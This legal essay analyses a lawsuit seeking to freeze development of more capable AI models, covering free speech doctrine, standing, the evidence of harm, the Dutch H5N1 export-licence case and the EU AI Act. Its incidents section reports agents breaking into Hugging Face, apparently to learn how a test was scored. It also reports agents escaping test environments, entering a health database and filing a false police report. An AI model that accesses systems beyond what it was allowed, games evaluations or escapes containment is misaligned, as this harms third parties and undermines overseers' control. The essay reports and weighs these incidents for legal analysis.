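Barthold's comparison with editing fits a developer's choice of data and objectives better than it fits the computation that follows. A freeze would mainly restrict the computation, because a company could still choose any texts and teach a model any opinions, as long as the model was no more capable than before. The companies could reply that capability and expression are hard to separate in a language model, because a more capable model writes better essays. They could add that a law forbidding novelists to write better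 than they already do would certainly restrict speech.

SpaceX's AI business may be the defendant most likely to raise a free speech objection. In its Colorado lawsuit, xAI (2026), now part of SpaceX, argued that the state was stopping developers from "producing speech that the State of Colorado dislikes". But that complaint was about a model's opinions, and the freeze would apply whatever those opinions were.

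### A tax on ink and a closed bookshop

If the companies can't show that training is expression, they can argue that stopping it burdens expression unfairly. *Minneapolis Star* would be their main precedent. Minnesota had a special tax on ink and paper that exempted the first $100,000 a publication used each year. In 1974 only 11 publishers paid it, and the Minneapolis Star's owner paid about two thirds of the total. The Supreme Court found no sign that the state had meant to punish anyone, but it struck down the tax because a government that can single out a few publishers can threaten them. The five companies could argue that they need computing power as publishers need ink, and that a freeze would stop them while their competitors carried on.

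The plaintiffs would prefer *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). An undercover deputy saw customers having sex and soliciting prostitution in an adult bookshop near Buffalo, New York. The district attorney sought to close the building for a year under a public health law against places used for prostitution. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the First Amendment did not bar the closure, because the sex had prompted it, not the books, and the law applied to any building used for prostitution. The Court distinguished *Minneapolis Star* as a case in which the burden inevitably fell on people engaged in expression.

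California's Unfair Competition Law is closer to the health law in *Arcara* than to the ink tax. It applies to businesses generally, including dentists and car dealers. The lawsuit does single out particular defendants, but so does every lawsuit. When an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the conduct that provokes the lawsuit isn't expressive, as it wasn't in *Arcara*. The case helps the plaintiffs much less on biological weapons, where part of the danger comes from the information a model provides.

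The remedies also differ. The Court noted that the bookseller could open another shop elsewhere, but a company under the freeze could not offer its new model anywhere, though it could keep selling the old one. The bookshop also won when the case returned to New York. The state's highest court held that the closure violated the state constitution because officials had not shown that milder measures, such as arresting the offenders, would fail. California's constitution has its own free speech clause, so the companies could ask a California judge to adopt the New York court's reasoning.

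### Would a freeze be a prior restraint?

No company appears to have made this argument yet, but it is easy to construct. Before any trial, a judge would forbid the companies to release models that don't yet exist, and could punish violations as contempt. The order would block everything a new model might write, almost all of it lawful. Calling the models a nuisance wouldn't necessarily save the order, since the law in *Near v. Minnesota* also treated scandalous newspapers as a public nuisance. If the freeze counted as a classic prior restraint, the plaintiffs would have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard, and forecasts of harm almost certainly can't satisfy it.

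The San Francisco court must follow the US Supreme Court on the First Amendment, and California's higher courts where the Supreme Court has not settled the point. It doesn't have to follow the Ninth Circuit's rulings on source code or climate disclosure, though it may find them persuasive. The most important California precedent is probably *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003). Andrew Bunner had posted the same kind of DVD-unlocking program as Eric Corley, and a trade group obtained a preliminary injunction against him for revealing its trade secrets. The California Supreme Court agreed that the program was speech but held that the injunction was content neutral and not a prior restraint, because it protected a trade secret and responded to alleged wrongdoing, regardless of Bunner's message.

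The court then asked whether the order burdened "no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest". This test comes from *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), which concerned protesters outside a Florida abortion clinic. It is somewhat stricter than ordinary intermediate scrutiny, because a judge writes an injunction for particular people and could more easily use it to silence them. Bunner eventually won under this test in 2004, when an appeals court lifted the injunction because the evidence did not show the program was still secret when he posted it.

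An injunction also has to be clear enough to obey. A new model can be better at chemistry and worse at hacking, so "more capable" is unclear until somebody chooses the tests. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, has said a pause must define which work has to stop and needs government inspections, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*. A trial judge has no inspectors but could appoint an expert to monitor the companies.

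### The injury requirement and the black hole case

The companies may never need a free speech defence if the plaintiffs can't show that the training of new models has injured them. In federal court the leading case on future injuries is *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law on the surveillance of foreigners abroad because they feared that officials would overhear their calls. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that they could not sue. For the injury to occur, the government had to target their contacts, use this particular law, get a court's approval, succeed in intercepting the calls and catch the plaintiffs' own conversations. Even if each of those five steps had an 80% chance, the chance of all five would be

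0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

The Court required an injury to be "certainly impending", though it acknowledged that a "substantial risk" had sometimes been enough. Some plaintiffs had paid for flights to avoid using the phone. The Court held that they couldn't create an injury by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm.

In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in federal court in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre particle accelerator under the French-Swiss border, because they feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The trial judge dismissed the case because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost and did not control the project, so the environmental law they relied on did not apply. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit agreed that the case should be dismissed, but on the ground that a "speculative fear of future harm" is not an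 injury. It added that even if the collider destroyed the Earth, the lack of an American environmental report could hardly be the cause. Germany's constitutional court rejected a similar complaint that year, holding that the complainant had to explain how the experiments could cause the damage, however large the feared damage was.

The freeze lawsuit is stronger than the collider case in two ways. The defendants control the models they build, so an order against them would at least stop those models. Also, physicists could reassure people about the collider by pointing out that cosmic rays have caused collisions with more energy than the collider's for billions of years without destroying the Earth. AI has no comparable natural experiment, and agents have already escaped from their test environments.

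The San Francisco court doesn't have to apply *Clapper*, which interprets a clause of the US Constitution that limits federal judges. But since 2004 California's Unfair Competition Law has required private plaintiffs to have suffered an "injury in fact" and lost money or property. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the state's Supreme Court took the meaning of "injury in fact" from federal cases, so a purely hypothetical injury isn't enough under that law either.

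According to UA.News, the nonprofits say near-daily AI crises force them to divert resources. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court allowed a doctors' group to sue an insurer after the group's staff had spent time responding to a policy it thought harmful. The response had to serve the group's existing mission and go beyond preparing for the lawsuit. Staff time spent on actual break-ins should therefore count for more than money spent preparing for extinction. The plaintiffs would still need to connect the diverted resources to each defendant. California's attorney general, by contrast, could bring the same kind of claim without showing personal injury.

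Moving the case to federal court might not help the companies much. If a federal judge decided that the plaintiffs had no injury under *Clapper*, the judge would usually send the case back to state court in San Francisco.

The companies could also argue that this is a job for legislators. California judges sometimes refuse to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complicated policy questions, and the state has already chosen to require disclosure in SB 53. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Democrats won back control of Congress days before the suit and have stressed the need to regulate AI. A cautious judge might therefore want to wait. But SB 53 has no provision allowing a developer to create a nuisance if it first publishes a report about it.

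### How strong is the evidence?

Judges sometimes stop a nuisance before it hurts anyone. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a toxic waste dump above an abandoned coal mine, because experts had convinced the trial judge that the ground would probably sink and let the chemicals out. One justice would have accepted a lower probability where the possible harm was very severe. The decision doesn't bind California courts, but a California judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction also weighs the plaintiffs' chance of winning and the harm to each side in the meantime. A strong showing on one can partly make up for a weak showing on the other. Extinction would outweigh almost anything in that comparison, as it does in the *Dennis* formula, so the quality of the evidence for that risk is crucial.

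#### Incidents

The Hugging Face break-in is the plaintiffs' best evidence because it has already happened. They allege that hundreds of agents took part and that OpenAI noticed only days later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring system worked. That suggests a disregard for other people's property more than a wish to hurt anyone, but the same disregard could be quite dangerous in an agent with access to a hospital.

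According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, agents also tried to hack a university library in New Mexico, entered an Australian government health database, filed a false report with the Philadelphia police and got round a paywall to read Georgia's vote counts. These incidents range from minor wrongs, such as reading vote counts without paying, to ones that can be major, such as access to health records. The plaintiffs add that companies were reportedly investigating thousands of other events, but a company that is still investigating an event hasn't yet established what happened. They claim in their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, that existing systems have "empowered terrorists", which would be among their most serious allegations if they could prove it.

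#### What the developers found

A developer's own findings are the next best evidence, especially when they lead it to act against its commercial interests. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and concluded that, without adequate controls, agents can now get around technical barriers and do dangerous things that no human directed, as Athrappully reports. A spokesperson later said that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The pause suggests that OpenAI believes the risk is real, since a firm doesn't usually stop work on its main product over an imaginary one. But it also suggests that OpenAI thinks better safeguards are possible, which the plaintiffs deny.

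In a filing on 10 November, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. This warning is weaker than it sounds because it describes the size of a possible loss but not its probability. Lawyers also draft such warnings broadly, since a company is more likely to be sued for omitting a risk than for including a remote one.

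#### The biology trial

The most careful experiment slightly favours the companies. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in 2026, researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with language models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble producing a virus from genetic material. About 5.2% of those with models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

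That is roughly four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if ten people with models had succeeded, the difference could have been due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, but chance could explain those differences too. The trial used models from mid-2025, and its result is good evidence that they did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. The result is weak evidence about what an expert could do with a 2026 model, and even weaker evidence about the future models that a freeze would prevent.

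#### Forecasts of extinction

The many forecasts the plaintiffs quote are their weakest evidence. In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", though the Hawaii plaintiff concedes that Altman was probably joking. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%, which isn't the same as a 25% chance of extinction. An Anthropic employee gave a 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans", according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports that David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety official, said the risks were worse than a nuclear power station meltdown.

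A court can generally admit a company's own statements as evidence against it, but that doesn't make the statements reliable. California's Supreme Court took a strict view of forecasts in *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small dental implant company claimed it had lost up to $1.2 billion in future profits because the university had mishandled a clinical trial. The court let the trial judge exclude the company's expert, whose estimate assumed the firm would have become a world leader. An expert who told the San Francisco court that there was a 25% chance of extinction would have to explain how they got that number, and so far nobody has a method that other experts accept.

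### Would a freeze prevent the proven harms?

The evidence supports some of the plaintiffs' fears much better than others.

| Harm | Has it happened? | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents enter other people's computers without instructions | Yes | The Hugging Face break-in and later incidents |
| Agents escape a developer's test environment | Yes, temporarily | OpenAI's own findings |
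| A model enables a beginner to make a dangerous virus | Not shown | A randomised trial with no clear effect |
| An AI cyberattack kills many people | Not shown | An inference from smaller break-ins |
| An AI system improves itself beyond human control | No | Forecasts and reasoning |
| AI causes human extinction | No | Forecasts and reasoning |

The first two harms came from existing models, which the freeze would leave in use. It would stop only more capable ones, so the plaintiffs have to argue that those would break in more often or do more damage when they did. That inference is reasonable but not certain. A model trained next year under better controls might be both more capable and easier to contain, and the freeze would forbid it too.

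Under the *Madsen* test, a judge would probably ask why a narrower order wouldn't be enough. The court could require better isolation during tests, limit what agents can reach on the internet, or order outside monitoring, which is close to what Florida wants from OpenAI. The nonprofits answer that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems, so no safeguard would suffice. A court could examine that claim by hearing from the engineers who repaired the test environments after July and from outsiders who have since tried to break them. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case for a freeze if agents kept escaping from each improved environment. If the repairs held, the court could order similar protections without stopping anyone from training a model.

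## Europe: the bird flu papers and the EU AI Act

The judge in San Francisco may have to decide whether training a model is speech before choosing a legal test. A European judge would probably spend less time on that question, because European law lets governments restrict expression for a fairly long list of reasons, and most of the argument is about whether a restriction goes too far.

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces it. The Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the institutions of the European Union (EU), and the 27 member states when they carry out EU law. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets the Charter.

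### Article 10 and proportionality

Article 10 of the Convention protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas. Its second paragraph allows "formalities, conditions, restrictions or penalties" that meet three requirements. The restriction must be prescribed by law, meaning that people can find the rule and roughly foresee how it will apply to them. It must pursue an aim the article lists, such as national security, public safety or the protection of health. And it must be necessary in a democratic society, which the Strasbourg court takes to mean that it meets a "pressing social need" and is proportionate to its aim. National authorities get some latitude in judging this, usually more for commercial speech than for political debate.

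*Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998) shows how the test works for disputed science. Hans Ulrich Hertel helped carry out a small study and concluded that microwaved food was dangerous. Household appliance makers sued, and Swiss courts forbade him to say so. The Strasbourg court found a violation of Article 10, reasoning in part that allowing only generally accepted ideas was unreasonable on a subject where certainty was unlikely.

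The Convention doesn't forbid prior restraints, but the Strasbourg court examines them with particular care. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), it accepted British injunctions against newspaper reports about *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's memoir, but only until the book went on sale in the United States in July 1987. After that, the information was no longer secret. Judge Warren, by contrast, refused to lift his order against The Progressive even after a researcher found similar information on a library shelf.

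Article 10 also seems to cover more of the technical means of communication than American law clearly does. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), a company wanted to show a Soviet television channel only to demonstrate a satellite dish. The court held that Article 10 protects the means of transmitting and receiving information as well as the content. A developer could argue that model weights are such a means, though a dish, unlike a model, only relays what somebody has broadcast.

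Article 11 of the EU Charter protects expression in nearly the same words as Article 10. Article 13 adds that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and that academic freedom "shall be respected". But another article of the Charter permits proportionate limits on all these rights, provided they leave the essence of the right intact.

Courts have said little about scientific freedom on its own. According to *Academic freedom in Europe*, the Strasbourg court treats academic freedom as a form of free expression, and the Court of Justice first dealt with Article 13 in a case about the Central European University's expulsion from Hungary. It is also unclear whether Article 13 would help an AI company. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* notes that neither its text nor the case law defines "research", so it might not cover the private sector.

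### Acting before the science is settled

The precautionary principle lets EU institutions act against a danger before scientists have proved it. The EU treaties mention the principle only for environmental policy, but the courts apply it to public health too. The leading case, *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. The EU banned this use in 1998 because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people and make related human medicines useless. The risk was hypothetical, inferred from laboratory research and knowledge of how resistance spreads.

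Pfizer sued and lost, even though the EU's scientific committee had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk. The court held that the institutions could depart from this advice if they gave reasons and had other evidence of comparable quality. They could act before any harm occurred, but they had to carry out a risk assessment first and could not rely on a "purely hypothetical" risk based on "mere conjecture". The court used "hypothetical" more narrowly than engineers or insurers do, to mean a fear with no scientific support.

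This is very close to the standard in the American *Turner* cases. The EU courts in Luxembourg would probably also reject the paperclip maximiser as grounds for regulation, but tests in which models broke into protected networks would probably justify some kind of precaution.

*Pfizer*, however, concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic used in animal feed, and did not involve expression. The precautionary principle addresses how much evidence a regulator needs before it acts, but a regulator that restricts expression must still show that the restriction is proportionate. A government would have needed a much stronger argument to ban a paper on virginiamycin than to ban the drug.

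### The ferret experiment

The Dutch government came closer to that situation in 2012, when it demanded an export licence for a scientific manuscript. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had been studying H5N1 bird flu, which had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. Nearly all of them had caught it from birds, because it did not spread easily between humans. Fouchier's team altered the virus and passed it between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do, until it could spread between them through the air. He announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent a paper to the journal *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in the United States, sent *Nature* a paper on similar research.

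Both studies had American funding, and the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. In December 2011, the board advised both teams to leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, the board worried that someone might use those details to build a virus deadlier than the 1918 influenza. The board's chair said the possible harm from publishing outweighed the benefits, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

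This hypothetical risk rested on two assumptions. The first, that the virus would spread between people, was an inference from Fouchier's laboratory finding that it could spread between ferrets. The second, that somebody would copy the work and release the virus, was a forecast about human behaviour, much like the one that divided Hans Bethe and Ray Kidder over the hydrogen bomb article. According to the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Improving biosecurity* (2013), the researchers also said the ferrets had become only mildly ill and none had died of the infection. Dutch security agencies thought a major biological attack unlikely, partly because it would require expertise and advanced equipment.

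The Academy distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A risk is a danger whose probability and effects people can calculate. Terrorism with an altered virus is an uncertainty because nobody can calculate its probability, but that doesn't mean the probability is low. The precautionary principle is meant for uncertainties.

In March 2012 the American board reviewed revised manuscripts and further explanations from the scientists and changed its mind, approving Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The board could only give advice, so no American court had to consider the First Amendment. If the federal government had tried to forbid publication, it would have faced the same demanding standard as in the Pentagon Papers case.

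### Why a manuscript needed an export licence

The Dutch government could use export law, though this was an unusual way to block publication. A 2009 EU regulation requires a licence to export "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its list of these items includes dangerous influenza viruses and related technology. *Science* is an American journal, so officials reasoned that sending it the manuscript would be an export. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), many of them wanted to block publication and had no other legal tool. A scientist who exported without a licence risked up to six years in prison.

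Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence because he did not want to set a precedent, and he called the demand censorship, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. In the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the state secretary for economic affairs denied that there was a publication ban. He said officials would weigh health, security and possible military use against scientific freedom before they decided. He also said that exporting the manuscript without a licence was forbidden, so denying the licence would have had the same effect as a ban.

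Erasmus applied for the licence under protest. Bleker (2012) told parliament on 27 April, in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken, Landbouw en Innovatie*, that he had granted it. He cited the American board's favourable advice and the US government's decision to accept it, so the compulsory Dutch procedure relied heavily on a voluntary American one. *Science* published the paper in June.

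### Two rulings that left the question open

Erasmus still wanted a court to rule that no licence had been needed. The regulation exempts "basic scientific research" and information already in the public domain. Fouchier argued that he had been trying to understand how the virus spreads between mammals, and that his methods were well known. The European Society for Virology (2015) later relied on the same two exemptions.

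The District Court of North Holland, in Haarlem, ruled for the government on 20 September 2013. It read the exemptions narrowly because it gave priority to preventing the spread of weapons. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), the court found that the work was not basic research because making the virus airborne was a practical goal, and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research.

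The distinction is hard to defend because almost every experiment has a practical goal, in the sense that the experimenter is trying to make something happen. A physicist who builds a detector to find a new particle is still doing basic research. But Fouchier had weakened his own case. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist whom Arms Control Law interviewed, noted that Fouchier sometimes called the work fundamental and at other times said it was meant to prevent bird flu or produce vaccines.

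As the Academy and CIDRAP News describe the ruling, the court considered scientific freedom mainly through the exemption. An Article 10 analysis would have raised different questions, starting with whether Fouchier could have foreseen that the regulation would apply, since the Academy says no government had ever applied it to a life sciences manuscript. National security and public safety were clearly legitimate aims. On necessity, the government could have pointed out that it granted the licence within a month of the American board's approval. Fouchier could have replied that an independent panel had just cleared the paper, so a second review protected nobody. I think the government would probably have won on this licence because the delay was short, but would have had much more trouble defending a refusal.

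Erasmus appealed, and in the summer of 2015 the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on procedural grounds. (Arms Control Law gives the date as 15 July, but van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, gives it as 22 June.) The court reasoned that Erasmus had received its licence, so it had nothing left to sue about and the Haarlem court should never have taken the case. The appeal court did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government could demand a licence, and scientific freedom played no part in the outcome.

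The Haarlem ruling no longer stood, but van der Bruggen said the common view was that researchers still had to ask for a licence, and that anyone who objected should go to court before applying. The health minister told parliament in October 2015 that the ruling left export control intact and that a licence requirement is not a ban in advance (Ziengs and Schippers, 2015, *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD)*). She compared the system to long-standing limits on publishing nuclear research methods.

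She also compared Dutch licensing with the conditions the United States attaches to research grants. Grant conditions control dangerous research less conspicuously, and they apply before anyone has a result to suppress. Governments have less of this leverage over AI because private investors fund most frontier models.

The case shows two weaknesses of using export law to control knowledge. First, the law applies based on where information is sent, so van der Bruggen thought a paper in a purely Dutch journal might formally need no licence, even if the whole world could read it online within minutes. Second, the law depends on a list of controlled items, and Fouchier pointed out that H7N9, a new bird flu virus that had killed 43 people in China by 2013, was not on it. The Academy wanted an independent committee to advise scientists from the start of a project, but van der Bruggen says the government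 decided in 2014 that its own offices had enough expertise.

### The AI Act's duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI models mostly as products. It sets special duties for "general-purpose" models with "systemic risk". The law defines this as a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, through a model's reach or through harm to such things as public health, safety or fundamental rights. The harm can be actual or "reasonably foreseeable", so it need not have happened. The Act's preamble mentions loss of human control and help with weapons or cyberattacks.

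The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight and each token, a word or piece of a word in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about

6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

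operations, just over the line. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. It can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it has to substantiate the claim. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The developer of a designated model must:

- evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
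- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so this is not a licensing scheme like the one in *Freedman*. The Act also excludes research on models before they reach the market, and models made solely for scientific research. A company that publishes weights might invoke these exclusions with an argument like Fouchier's, describing the release as a contribution to science. If judges read the exclusions as narrowly as the Haarlem court read the export rules, a general public release would not qualify.

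Open-source developers get a partial exemption. If they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model under a free licence, they don't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and business customers. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so an open-weight model above the threshold has the same duties as a closed one.

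These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk where the Commission's evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act does not repeat that condition for withdrawal, even though withdrawal is more drastic, and requires only that the action be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably insist on comparable evidence, because under the principle of proportionality a heavier burden needs more justification.

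No European court has ruled on whether these duties violate freedom of expression, and nobody seems to have challenged them on that ground. A challenge would be strongest on risks from what a model says. The preamble also lists disinformation as a possible systemic risk, and a developer that must reduce it may train its model to avoid lawful opinions. The Ninth Circuit had a similar worry about California's child safety assessments. But the Act counts harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, as a systemic risk, so the Commission would have to consider the harm from too much caution as well.

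### A refused open-weight release

Suppose a French company wants to publish the weights of a model it trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. In tests without safeguards, the model breaks into 18 of 40 simulated hospital networks, while the best existing open-weight model breaks into 5. The Commission forbids the company to publish the weights but lets it sell access through an API.

The company could ask the EU's General Court in Luxembourg to annul the order, and to suspend it in the meantime if waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm. Following *Autronic*, the judges might accept that the order interferes with expression. That would help the company, because EU courts review limits on fundamental rights more strictly than economic regulation, which they usually overturn only if it is manifestly inappropriate. Even under the more lenient standard, the Commission would need more than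 conjecture to justify the order.

The rest of the case would be about proportionality. The order has a basis in the Act and serves public safety, and the comparison with the older model suggests that publishing would add to the danger. The company could propose a milder restriction, such as giving the weights only to approved researchers, or waiting six months while hospitals fix the flaws the tests exposed. If one of these would work about as well, a permanent refusal would be disproportionate. The order would become hard to justify if a rival published an equally capable model, for the same reason that the *Spycatcher* injunctions did. On these facts, I expect the Commission would win, at least if the refusal were temporary.

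Suppose that Congress had passed the same law and an American agency had issued the same order. If a court treated releasing weights as conduct and applied rational basis review, the First Amendment would not require the agency to produce any tests. Under intermediate scrutiny, the argument would be much like the one in Luxembourg, and the hospital results would probably be enough. If the court treated the order as a classic prior restraint, the agency would probably lose. Somebody would still have to download the model and attack a hospital, so the agency could not show that publication would "surely" cause immediate damage. European law therefore requires more evidence than the most lenient American test and less than the strictest, and an American developer can't know which test to prepare for until a court decides how to classify a file of weights.
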